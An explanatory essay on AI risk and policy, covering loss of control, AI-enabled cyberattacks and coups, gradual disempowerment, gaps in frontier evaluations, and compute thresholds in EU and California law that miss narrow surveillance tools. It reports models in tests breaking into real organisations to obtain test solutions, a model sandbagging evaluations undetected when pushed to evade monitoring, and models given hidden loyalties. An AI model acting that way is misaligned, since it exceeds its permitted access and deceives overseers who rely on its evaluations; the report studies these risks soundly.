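| Copy itself to other computers | Yes, worms did this in the 1980s |
| Keep getting money and computing power | Only until banks and hosting companies block its one method |
| Hide from its operators, or talk people into helping | Hardly, since each person asks different questions |
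| Survive a determined effort to shut it down | No, because it would have to respond to many organisations at once |

To cause loss of control, an AI system would need access to money, computers or equipment as well as general ability. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, all the access and abilities they need to cause loss of control. A wrong goal or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger it. They think society will very probably face such a threat eventually, because companies and governments have strong reasons to give AI more access. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is. They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, which an operator can do without knowing exactly how capable the system is.

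### Cyberattack before and after AI agents

Cyberattacks used to depend on narrow programs and skilled people. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. It followed fixed instructions and used no AI. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck lost $135 million in sales and spent another $175 million, and the delivery company FedEx lost $300 million, according to CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M*.

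Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, call NotPetya the most damaging cyberattack in history. They found that the disruption spread from the companies it hit to their customers, which amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few other suppliers lost more.

NotPetya is usually estimated to have caused $10 billion in damage, or about 0.01 per cent of the world's economic output in 2017. That is a large loss, but not a severe harm. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* calls NotPetya's reputation overblown and rates the attack as below average for a cyber catastrophe. Most of the damage also fell outside Ukraine, the intended target.

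A severe attack would probably have to cut off power, water or hospital care across a large area for weeks. That takes many experts, because each operator has different equipment and will be repairing it during the attack. Until recently, only people could do this work, and few people had the skills.

AI agents began to change this in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It released the model on 3 September with stronger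 protections against misuse, and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Less capable models had already left their test environments. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, and the models were trying to obtain the test's solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents did their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. At one minute per event, a person would need about seven working weeks. OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks beforehand, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

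Anthropic then checked its own tests and described three similar cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models had been told to break into a fictional target but gained access to real organisations. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic found the cases among more than 141,000 test runs and that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies.

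These incidents are good evidence that existing agents can carry out long chains of steps that nobody planned for them. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because the models were working on tasks that people had set, and the damage was far from severe.

Narrow malware is enough to cause losses in the billions, and a general model can increase the threat by doing the work of scarce experts. Attacking thousands of different organisations at once and adapting to each one's defences would require general agency, since no government employs enough hackers for that. OpenAI argues that the same abilities can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. That is plausible for a large software company, but a small water utility may not have anyone free to install the fixes.

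### Seizing power without soldiers

Seizing power illegally has always required many people to go along with it. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the commandos they expected to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs the consent of the people who now hold those jobs. They describe three ways this could happen:

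- A head of state could order the army to use AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- Someone at an AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty. The models might pass it on to the later models they help to build, including some that the army buys.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design and cyberattack.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is 82 per cent with 20 people, but about 0.004 per cent with 1,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Real plotters choose people they trust and can sometimes survive a leak, so the second figure probably understates a large plot's chances.

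Narrow tools can already reduce the number of people a ruler needs. Surveillance can help identify disloyal officers, and drones can do some of the shooting. But someone still has to repair the drones, run the ministries and deal with provinces that reject the new government, and what those jobs require changes with the situation.

A handful of people would need AI with general agency to seize power against the wishes of almost everyone who works for the state. Ordinary coups need no AI, and armies carried out many of them in the twentieth century. No AI system available in December 2026 is known to be capable of running an army or a ministry, so a takeover by so few people depends on further progress. It also depends on governments giving AI systems those jobs.

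Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to make AI systems refuse to help with coups and to check them for hidden loyalties. They also want more than one group to have access to the most capable systems. A model that refused illegal orders would restore part of the check that soldiers once provided. But governments may not want to buy such a model. The US defence department has already moved to replace a supplier that insisted on limits on how the department could use AI.

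### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without a coup or a rogue AI system. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and because people steer them directly by voting and choosing what to buy. If AI does the work, the need for people disappears and their direct control weakens.

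Competition would drive the change. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that let faster AI systems decide, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. A remedy for economic problems could cause political ones. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible and might end in extinction. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

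Much of this argument fails if automation stays narrow. Machines took over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of US economic output has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. They expect AI to be different because it could replace people in nearly every kind of mental work, including the jobs displaced workers would otherwise move to.

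| Part of the argument | How much survives with narrow automation alone |
|---|---|
| Workers lose most of their income and bargaining power | Little, because people can move to other tasks |
| Governments stop depending on taxpayers | Some, since oil revenue has had this effect without AI |
| Police and soldiers can no longer hold a ruler back by refusing orders | Some, through surveillance and autonomous drones |
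| AI systems make and select most of what people read and watch | About half, since feeds already do the selecting |
| The losses reinforce each other until nobody can reverse them | Little, because the economy and the state still need people |

Gradual disempowerment therefore requires general agency, but it could happen without any single AI system planning it, if many systems each did their assigned jobs well while people's influence declined. Chin likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems together. In Chin's version, AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic needs.

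The evidence for this threat is weaker than for the others. Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument rather than measurements, and suggest tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario and Kasirzadeh's, and notes that such gradual accounts depend on uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped before AI could do most jobs, workers would keep much of their bargaining power. Governments could also act while voters still have influence over them, although competition between countries would make this harder.

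### Should safety work concentrate on general systems?

There is a good case for prioritising general systems, because they could cause a total or permanent catastrophe, whereas most harm from narrow tools leaves survivors who can rebuild. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive would mean about 83 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody has the data to calculate the real figure.

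General models also make many narrow threats worse. They can read the calls that a narrow tool transcribes and help a novice use a biological design program. A method that reliably stopped general models from helping with such tasks would reduce several dangers.

Narrow tools, by contrast, depend on people, who can refuse orders or lose elections, but these checks don't always prevent harm. Officials in Xinjiang carried out the detentions, and Australia's government ran Robodebt for years despite legal advice against its method.

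*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also argues that harm from existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe any official source would find it harder to contain a pandemic.

On balance, the possibility of permanent catastrophe justifies devoting a large share of safety research to general systems, but work on narrow tools shouldn't wait, because research on general systems will often do nothing to prevent harm from them. For example, training a language model to refuse a request doesn't limit who may search a number-plate database.

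### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the focus on catastrophe is itself harmful. They point to wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, wage theft by management software and deepfake pornography. In their view, AI companies use talk of extinction to steer regulators towards imaginary dangers, and governments then accept weak voluntary promises. They also claimed that language models cannot reason, which now looks wrong, but their point about regulators does not depend on that claim.

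*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophy paper, questions the steps in this argument. For example, it suggests that ChatGPT could have caused both the talk of extinction and the boom in AI investment, so the talk may not have caused the boom. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and call for self-regulation could distract from present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial with a complaint similar to Hanna and Bender's, asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

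The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw items about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated several risks.

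The items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same items changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The researchers tested many hypotheses, so they corrected the results for the chance of false positives.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment to measure it | Repeat in June 2024 |
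|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | Up 0.18, significant | Up 0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Up 0.36, not significant | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happen, 1 to 10 | Down 0.42, just short of significant | Up 0.11, not significant |

Only the drop in perceived impact fits the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the larger repeat. People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) add that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, while messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern.

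The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make people care less about present harms. They did not test the effect of years of such coverage, and they did not study regulators or funders, who were Hanna and Bender's main concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about institutions, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Voters can worry about both extinction and wrongful arrest, but if a regulator's ten AI specialists spend the year on frontier models, none are left to inspect police cameras.

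## Why do capability evaluations miss harms from narrow tools?

Capability evaluations of frontier models are now long and expensive, and their results affect what companies release. Police cameras and benefit-scoring programs rarely undergo similar evaluations, and most would pass if they did.

### An evaluation from June 2026

A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a new model. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but only a small number of vetted partners could use Mythos.

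Anthropic started from particular threats and set levels of ability for them, including two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

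Testers learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer, so many of the tests used a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Even this version seemed to hold back on a small share of tasks, though Anthropic doubts that this changed the results. Tests with the safeguards on measure what the public can get from the model. Fable uses programs called classifiers to detect requests about subjects such as biology or hacking, and it can pass those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. With the safeguards on, Fable therefore did about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests.

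Evaluators also have to compare the results with what people can do without the model. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked on a new chemical agent with the model's help, and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave a significant advantage, although a comparison group of three is very small. The model also made arithmetic errors and produced over-optimistic plans.

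Another exercise tested a beneficial task that needs similar skills. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered rice fungus. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, or about 36 times as long. However, no team worked without AI, so this time comparison rests on the graders' judgement.

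Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models had. It released Fable with the classifiers and limited Mythos to the vetted partners. The company rated the remaining risk from new weapons as low but higher than for any of its previous models, and acknowledged that a determined state might get hold of the unrestricted version.

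OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a similar process. Automated tests indicate whether a model may have reached a danger level, and experts can then investigate. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

Such results can delay a company's training plans. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking. The tests can also miss dangers they are meant to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

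### What companies test for

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve AI developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table shows how many of those policies cover each risk, based on METR's short summaries.

| Risk | Policies that cover it |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Hacking or malware | 11 |
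| AI that speeds up AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or AI acting on its own | 5 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |
| Mass surveillance | 0 |

Naver and xAI also list misuse in general, which could include surveillance, but METR's examples for them are weapons and cyberattacks.

Some companies have changed their policies since METR's comparison. By June 2026, Anthropic was using version 3.3 of its policy. Besides the two weapons levels, its system card covers AI systems that act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings and systems that could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics and AI.

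OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not surveillance. When it published the document on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### OpenAI's five criteria

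Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a risk must meet all five criteria to be among those OpenAI tracks most closely. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a third version by early December.

The table applies the criteria to surveillance of a whole population, first with narrow tools alone and then with a language model that reads everyone's messages.

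| Criterion | What it requires | Narrow tools alone | With a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A route to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible | Fails, because no frontier AI is involved | Probably passes |
| Measurable | Tests of ability that closely track the potential for harm | Mostly fails, because the danger depends on the user | Passes in part |
| Severe | Harm above a set level | Unclear | Unclear |
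| Net new | Harm that was not possible at that scale or cost, or for that actor, with the tools of about 2021 | Fails | Probably passes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can put right | Usually fails | Usually fails |

Harms from narrow tools most clearly fail OpenAI's "net new" criterion. In 2017, China's government was already using such tools to help choose whom to detain in Xinjiang, well before OpenAI's example cutoff of 2021. Surveillance with a language model would more plausibly count as new, because the model can read a whole country's calls more cheaply than any team of analysts could.

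Whether surveillance counts as a severe harm depends on the definition. OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". This definition doesn't include lasting loss of liberty. The detention of up to a million people would qualify only if their treatment in the camps counted as grave injury, or if their lost years were valued at hundreds of billions of dollars.

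The last criterion excludes most harm that builds up slowly. A person taken to a camp is harmed at once, but a population may take years to learn to censor itself. A later government can also switch the cameras off. The harm would be irremediable if surveillance made a government permanent, but there isn't good evidence that it can.

OpenAI, for example, removed persuasion from version 2 of the framework because it did not fit the criteria, and argued that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Manipulation returned in the 2026 governance framework, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, because much of the danger comes from organised campaigns.

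### Why the tests miss narrow tools

The simplest reason is that most makers of narrow tools don't publish such policies. The twelve companies in METR's comparison develop large general-purpose models, and they don't include Flock, which sells number-plate cameras, or the face recognition company Neurotechnology. The Australian officials who built Robodebt had even less reason to think of testing their program for catastrophic risk.

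Nvidia has a frontier safety policy and also gives away Parakeet, the speech recogniser that could transcribe a country's calls, but METR does not list surveillance among the risks for the company. METR also quotes G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, as saying it should develop safeguards for biological design tools, so a frontier safety policy can cover specialised models if a company wants it to.

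Testing every tool separately would still miss much of the danger, because surveillance depends on combining them. Suppose that on a given day a city's cameras can place 40 per cent of residents, its plate readers 30 per cent and its phone records 50 per cent. If these chances are independent, the three together can place

1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 79 per cent.

With these invented figures, no test of a single tool would show more than 50 per cent. In Xinjiang, the platform that joined the records mattered more than any one camera. Frontier evaluations sometimes test combinations. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for biology includes a model connected to laboratory equipment. But these tests always centre on a general model, and many surveillance networks do not have one.

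A model test also can't show who will use a tool, or on how many people. Police in London and Hong Kong could buy the same face matcher, and its test score would be the same. What they do with the matches depends on their watchlists, the courts and the government. The safeguards in OpenAI's framework depend on the company being able to refuse a malicious user, catch one through monitoring or give access only to people it trusts. With surveillance, the dangerous user may be the paying customer, running the software on its own computers.

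Finally, harm that builds up may never cross a threshold. OpenAI's governance framework mentions more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from "a single incident". Robodebt's unlawful claims came to more than US$1 billion, but they were spread over four years and hundreds of thousands of people. They would cross the threshold only if the whole scheme were counted as one incident.

The choice of baseline also affects which harms an evaluation misses. If each new model were 10 per cent more helpful to an attacker than the last, every comparison with the previous model would look reassuring, yet after ten models the help would be 2.6 times as great (1.1¹⁰). OpenAI avoids this in its biology tests by comparing new models with the tools of 2021, which is sensible for general models. But using the same year to decide what is "net new" makes the face recognition and plate readers of 2021 part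 of the baseline, however much harm people later do with them.

### When a better score makes things worse

NIST's face recognition tests measure accuracy. The results help buyers and can reveal unfair differences between groups, but they do not show whether a government should be searching for the people on its list.

Suppose police want to find 1,000 activists in a crowd of half a million. A poor matcher recognises 60 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people, so police find 600 activists and get about 500 false alarms. A better matcher recognises 90 per cent and wrongly flags one in every 100,000, so police find 900 activists and get about five false alarms.

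The software improved in the same way whoever the 1,000 people were. If they were wanted for murder, nearly everyone would prefer the second matcher. If they were peaceful critics of the government, the first matcher's errors would have protected 400 of them, compared with 100 for the second, although the 500 people stopped by mistake would be worse off with the first.

In Beraja and colleagues' study of Chinese prefectures, face recognition software seemed to dampen unrest more when police also bought high-resolution cameras. Clearer pictures probably let the software recognise more people. But the economists did not measure accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence that greater accuracy makes repression more effective.

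### Were frontier evaluations ever meant to do this?

Defenders of capability evaluations can fairly reply that the tests are meant to find new dangers in new models, not to prevent misuse of existing tools. Anthropic can't inspect a Chinese police database, and a biologist who tests language models for weapons knowledge is unlikely to be the best person to examine a benefits agency.

A narrow focus also has advantages. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that it deals with many lesser harms in other ways. Testing for a long list of risks might make each test superficial. The delays to Astra suggest that a few specific thresholds can make a company change its plans.

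This reply is mostly right about tools that AI companies do not make, and weaker where their own models add to surveillance. Anthropic tried to prevent Claude from being used for mass surveillance of Americans, but it relied on a contract rather than a finding that the model had reached a danger level. When the customer objected to the contract, Anthropic had no test result to point to. With a measured level for something like "can identify the organisers in a million private messages", both sides would at least have known what they were arguing about.

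Governments may also mistake a passed evaluation for evidence that AI in general is under control. Even if a company discloses everything about its tests for biological weapons, those disclosures won't reveal how many people a police force has wrongly put on a watchlist.

### Evaluating how organisations use AI

One alternative is to evaluate how a system is used as well as the system itself. Weidinger and colleagues proposed three levels of evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Capability evaluation tests the system on its own, human interaction evaluation covers what happens when people use it, and systemic impact evaluation covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment.

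The framework's example is misinformation. Testers can first measure how often a model produces false statements, but they need to study users to find out whether people believe those statements. Some effects, such as a change in trust in public media, appear only at scale, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes in its summary of the framework.

Weidinger and colleagues wrote about generative AI, but the levels suit face recognition just as well.

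| Level | Question about face recognition | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the software match the wrong person? | NIST's tests |
| Human interaction | What happens when police use it in a crowd? | Mansfield's study in London and Cardiff |
| Systemic impact | Does it change how often people protest? | Beraja and colleagues' study of Chinese prefectures |

Studies at the second level can be practical and fairly quick. Mansfield's study showed how errors changed with the threshold, and London's police now use a threshold at which the study found no false alerts. Frontier developers have also partly moved to this level. For example, Anthropic's trial with chemists measured what people could do with the model.

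Evaluation at the third level is much slower. Beraja and colleagues used data that ended in 2020 and published their results in 2023, long after the police had bought the software. Such studies also need data that a government or company may refuse to share. Evaluators can use the framework to identify what evidence is missing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to collect it.

An impact assessment is meant to catch problems before an organisation starts using a system. Officials write down whom the system will affect, what errors it may make, who will check the results and how people can appeal. Unlike a capability evaluation, the assessment can cover several tools at once and take account of who is using them.

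There is little evidence that these assessments prevent harm, and most of it comes from individual cases. South Wales Police had written an assessment for its use of live facial recognition, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal found it deficient and ruled that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. The assessment did not prevent the failure, though it gave the court something specific to examine. Robodebt is more discouraging, because the government went ahead despite legal advice. An assessment is much more useful if someone outside the project has the power to stop the project.

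Incident monitoring means looking for harm after a system is in use. It worked well after the May 2010 stock market crash because regulators had a full record of the trades. It has worked less well for AI agents. OpenAI missed early signs of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic found its own cases only when it reviewed old tests.

The results also depend on who counts as a victim and who keeps the records. London's police publish their false alerts, which lets outsiders check the error rate. But a correct match with someone who should never have been on the watchlist doesn't count as a false alert. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they probably miss harm in places where journalists can't work freely. In Xinjiang the police kept the records, and outsiders have seen only fragments.

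## Why do laws aimed at frontier models miss narrow tools?

California, New York and the European Union (EU) use training compute as one criterion for deciding which models companies must test for catastrophic risk. Face matchers and speech recognisers fall outside these rules both because they take too little compute to train and because they do too few things. Changing only one of these conditions would still leave most narrow tools out.

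### Why lawmakers count computation

Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained and tested, and even then experts can disagree about the results. Developers know much earlier how much compute training will take, because they have to reserve the chips before it starts. This lets the EU's AI Act require a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, even if training is still going on.

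The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to work out the figure. For a typical large language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of text therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The other way is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent.

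By the second method, an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, would need about 5.6 million hours at half its top speed to perform 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $11 million, and 10²⁶ operations would cost ten times as much. A threshold this high spares universities and small companies the paperwork.

Compute also correlates fairly well with general ability, since language models trained with more of it have tended to improve at many tasks. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable measure for now. The table shows the main thresholds in force.

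| Training compute | Where it applies | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP | EU, as a sign that a model is general-purpose | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | EU, as a presumption of "systemic risk" | Model evaluations, work to reduce risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
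| More than 10²⁶ operations | California | Public reports on new models and reports of serious incidents, plus a published safety framework from the largest developers |

Few models reach the upper levels. In an earlier count, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The compute behind a face matcher

A face recognition network can be used for surveillance and still fall far below these thresholds. Such a network turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, and *ArcFace* (2018) described a training method that makes the lists for different people differ more. Deng, Guo and colleagues publicly released their code and trained models. Their main training set had 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people.

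Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a formula that suits such a network:

training compute = operations per image × 3 × images × passes over the data.

The 3 is there because the network first processes each image and then works backwards to adjust its parameters, which takes about twice as many operations again. OpenVINO's *face-recognition-resnet100-arcface-onnx*, a specification page for the larger of the two ArcFace networks, puts the cost of processing one image at 24.2 billion operations. Deng and colleagues trained in 180,000 steps of 512 images each, which makes about 92 million images, or 16 passes over the data. The total is

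24.2 billion × 3 × 92 million ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The figure for operations per image is probably about right, because *Lightweight Face Recognition Challenge* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives 29.7 billion for a somewhat deeper network of the same type. A laptop that performs a trillion operations a second could do the whole calculation in about 11 weeks, but would take more than three million years to reach California's threshold.

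A later version of *ArcFace* trained on 12 million pictures for 18 passes, which took about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Commercial developers may use far more data. *WebFace260M* (2021) lists a private Facebook collection of 500 million face pictures from 2015. Training the same network on all of them for 18 passes would take about 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's lowest threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Vendors rarely publish their training details, so some may use more. But even with 500 million pictures, a vendor would reach the threshold only with a network that used about 150 times as much compute per picture.

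### The compute behind a speech recogniser

Speech recognisers come closer to the lowest threshold. *OWLS* (2025) describes a family of research models for transcription and translation. The largest has 18 billion parameters, and the developers trained one version on 360,000 hours of speech.

The formula for language models gives a rough estimate of training compute if each slice of sound is treated as a token. At 50 slices a second, 360,000 hours contain about 65 billion slices, so one pass over the data takes about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × 18 billion parameters × 65 billion slices). Five passes would take about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. The slice rate and the number of passes are assumptions, and the method probably overstates the total because only part of such a network processes every slice.

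| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | 10²³ is larger by | 10²⁵ is larger by | 10²⁶ is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 2018 | 6.7 × 10¹⁸ | 15,000 times | 1.5 million times | 15 million times |
| ArcFace, later version | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 6,400 times | 640,000 times | 6.4 million times |
| The same network with 500 million pictures | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 150 times | 15,000 times | 150,000 times |
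| Largest OWLS model, five passes | 3.5 × 10²² | 3 times | 290 times | 2,900 times |

A government that wanted to transcribe phone calls would not need the largest model. On a standard test of read English, the OWLS model with 1 billion parameters had an error rate of 2.3 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for the 18-billion-parameter model. The gap was wider in Korean, at 17.5 per cent compared with 15.2. Extra compute improves accuracy only slightly, at least for well-covered languages.

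Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but they would have to lower it a lot. A limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP would cover the ArcFace network and any other model that a laptop could train in 12 days. Thousands of students would have to file reports, and the regulator would learn very little about which police forces were searching for whom.

### Too narrow at any size

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would not cover a transcription model, even one that exceeded the EU's first threshold of 10²³ FLOP of training compute. A general-purpose model must be able to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Exceeding the threshold is only an indication of this ability, and it counts only for models that generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt.

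Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP specifically to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if transcribing speech is all it can do well, even though it produces text and is ten times over the threshold. The same reasoning excludes a model of that size trained only to turn text into speech, which is what a voice-cloning program does. Examples of other excluded models are those that play chess, sharpen pictures or forecast the weather.

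A face matcher meets fewer of the criteria than the transcription model, because it outputs a list of numbers rather than text. A license plate reader does output letters and digits, but it doesn't perform a wide range of tasks.

A model below 10²³ FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile for its size. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer of a model above that level can argue that it is not among the most advanced. These exceptions let the Commission correct mistakes caused by relying on compute. None of them can bring a narrow tool under these rules, because the Commission can consider systemic risk only for general-purpose models.

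The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models.

The exclusion is reasonable because many companies build products on general-purpose models and need the developers to tell them how the models work and what they can do. A transcription program has fewer possible uses, so the authorities can more easily regulate those uses directly, and other parts of the AI Act ban or restrict some of them. The exclusion matters most where such rules are missing or exempt the police.

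### Surveillance under California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, signed on 29 September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The full text, available in the AI law database AGORA as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), sets several conditions that a harm must meet before these duties apply.

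The law covers "frontier models", which it defines as "foundation models" trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

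The definition of "catastrophic risk" adds conditions. The table applies them to a government that watches a whole population, first with narrow tools alone and then with a frontier language model that reads everyone's calls.

| Condition in SB 53 | Narrow tools alone | With a frontier language model |
|---|---|---|
| The model is designed for generality | Not met | Met |
| Training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Not met | Met |
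| More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion | Usually not met, because lost liberty does not count | Usually not met, for the same reason |
| The harm comes from a single incident | Not met, because it builds up over years | Not met |
| The model helps make or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain acts without meaningful human supervision, or evades control | Not met | Usually not met, because officials supervise it and it does what they ask |
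| The harm does not come from lawful activity of the federal government | Depends on who is watching, and whether it is legal | Depends on the same things |

The condition about unsupervised acts covers only cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It does not cover kidnapping or false imprisonment, so an AI system that had people wrongly locked up without any official checking its decisions would not meet the condition unless it also did something that is covered.

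The federal exclusion covers only lawful activity and does not mention state or city police. But much of the surveillance that worries civil liberties groups may be legal. If the warrantless purchases of location records that Anthropic objected to are lawful, the clause would exclude any harm from analysing those records.

Another exclusion applies when a frontier model works with other software and does not "materially contribute" to the harm. A developer whose language model summarised the output of a camera network could argue that the cameras and the database caused the harm. That argument would be weak if the model had picked out the people police then arrested, and stronger if it had only tidied up police reports.

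SB 53 misses autonomous weapons for a different reason. Suppose a group released drones that ran small vision models and killed 60 people in a market without human supervision. The death toll would exceed the law's minimum, the deaths would come from one incident, and the conduct would be murder if a person had done it. The drones would fall outside SB 53 only because their models were too small and too specialised. Extending the law to such models could cover the drones, but it would do almost nothing about surveillance, which also fails most of the other conditions.

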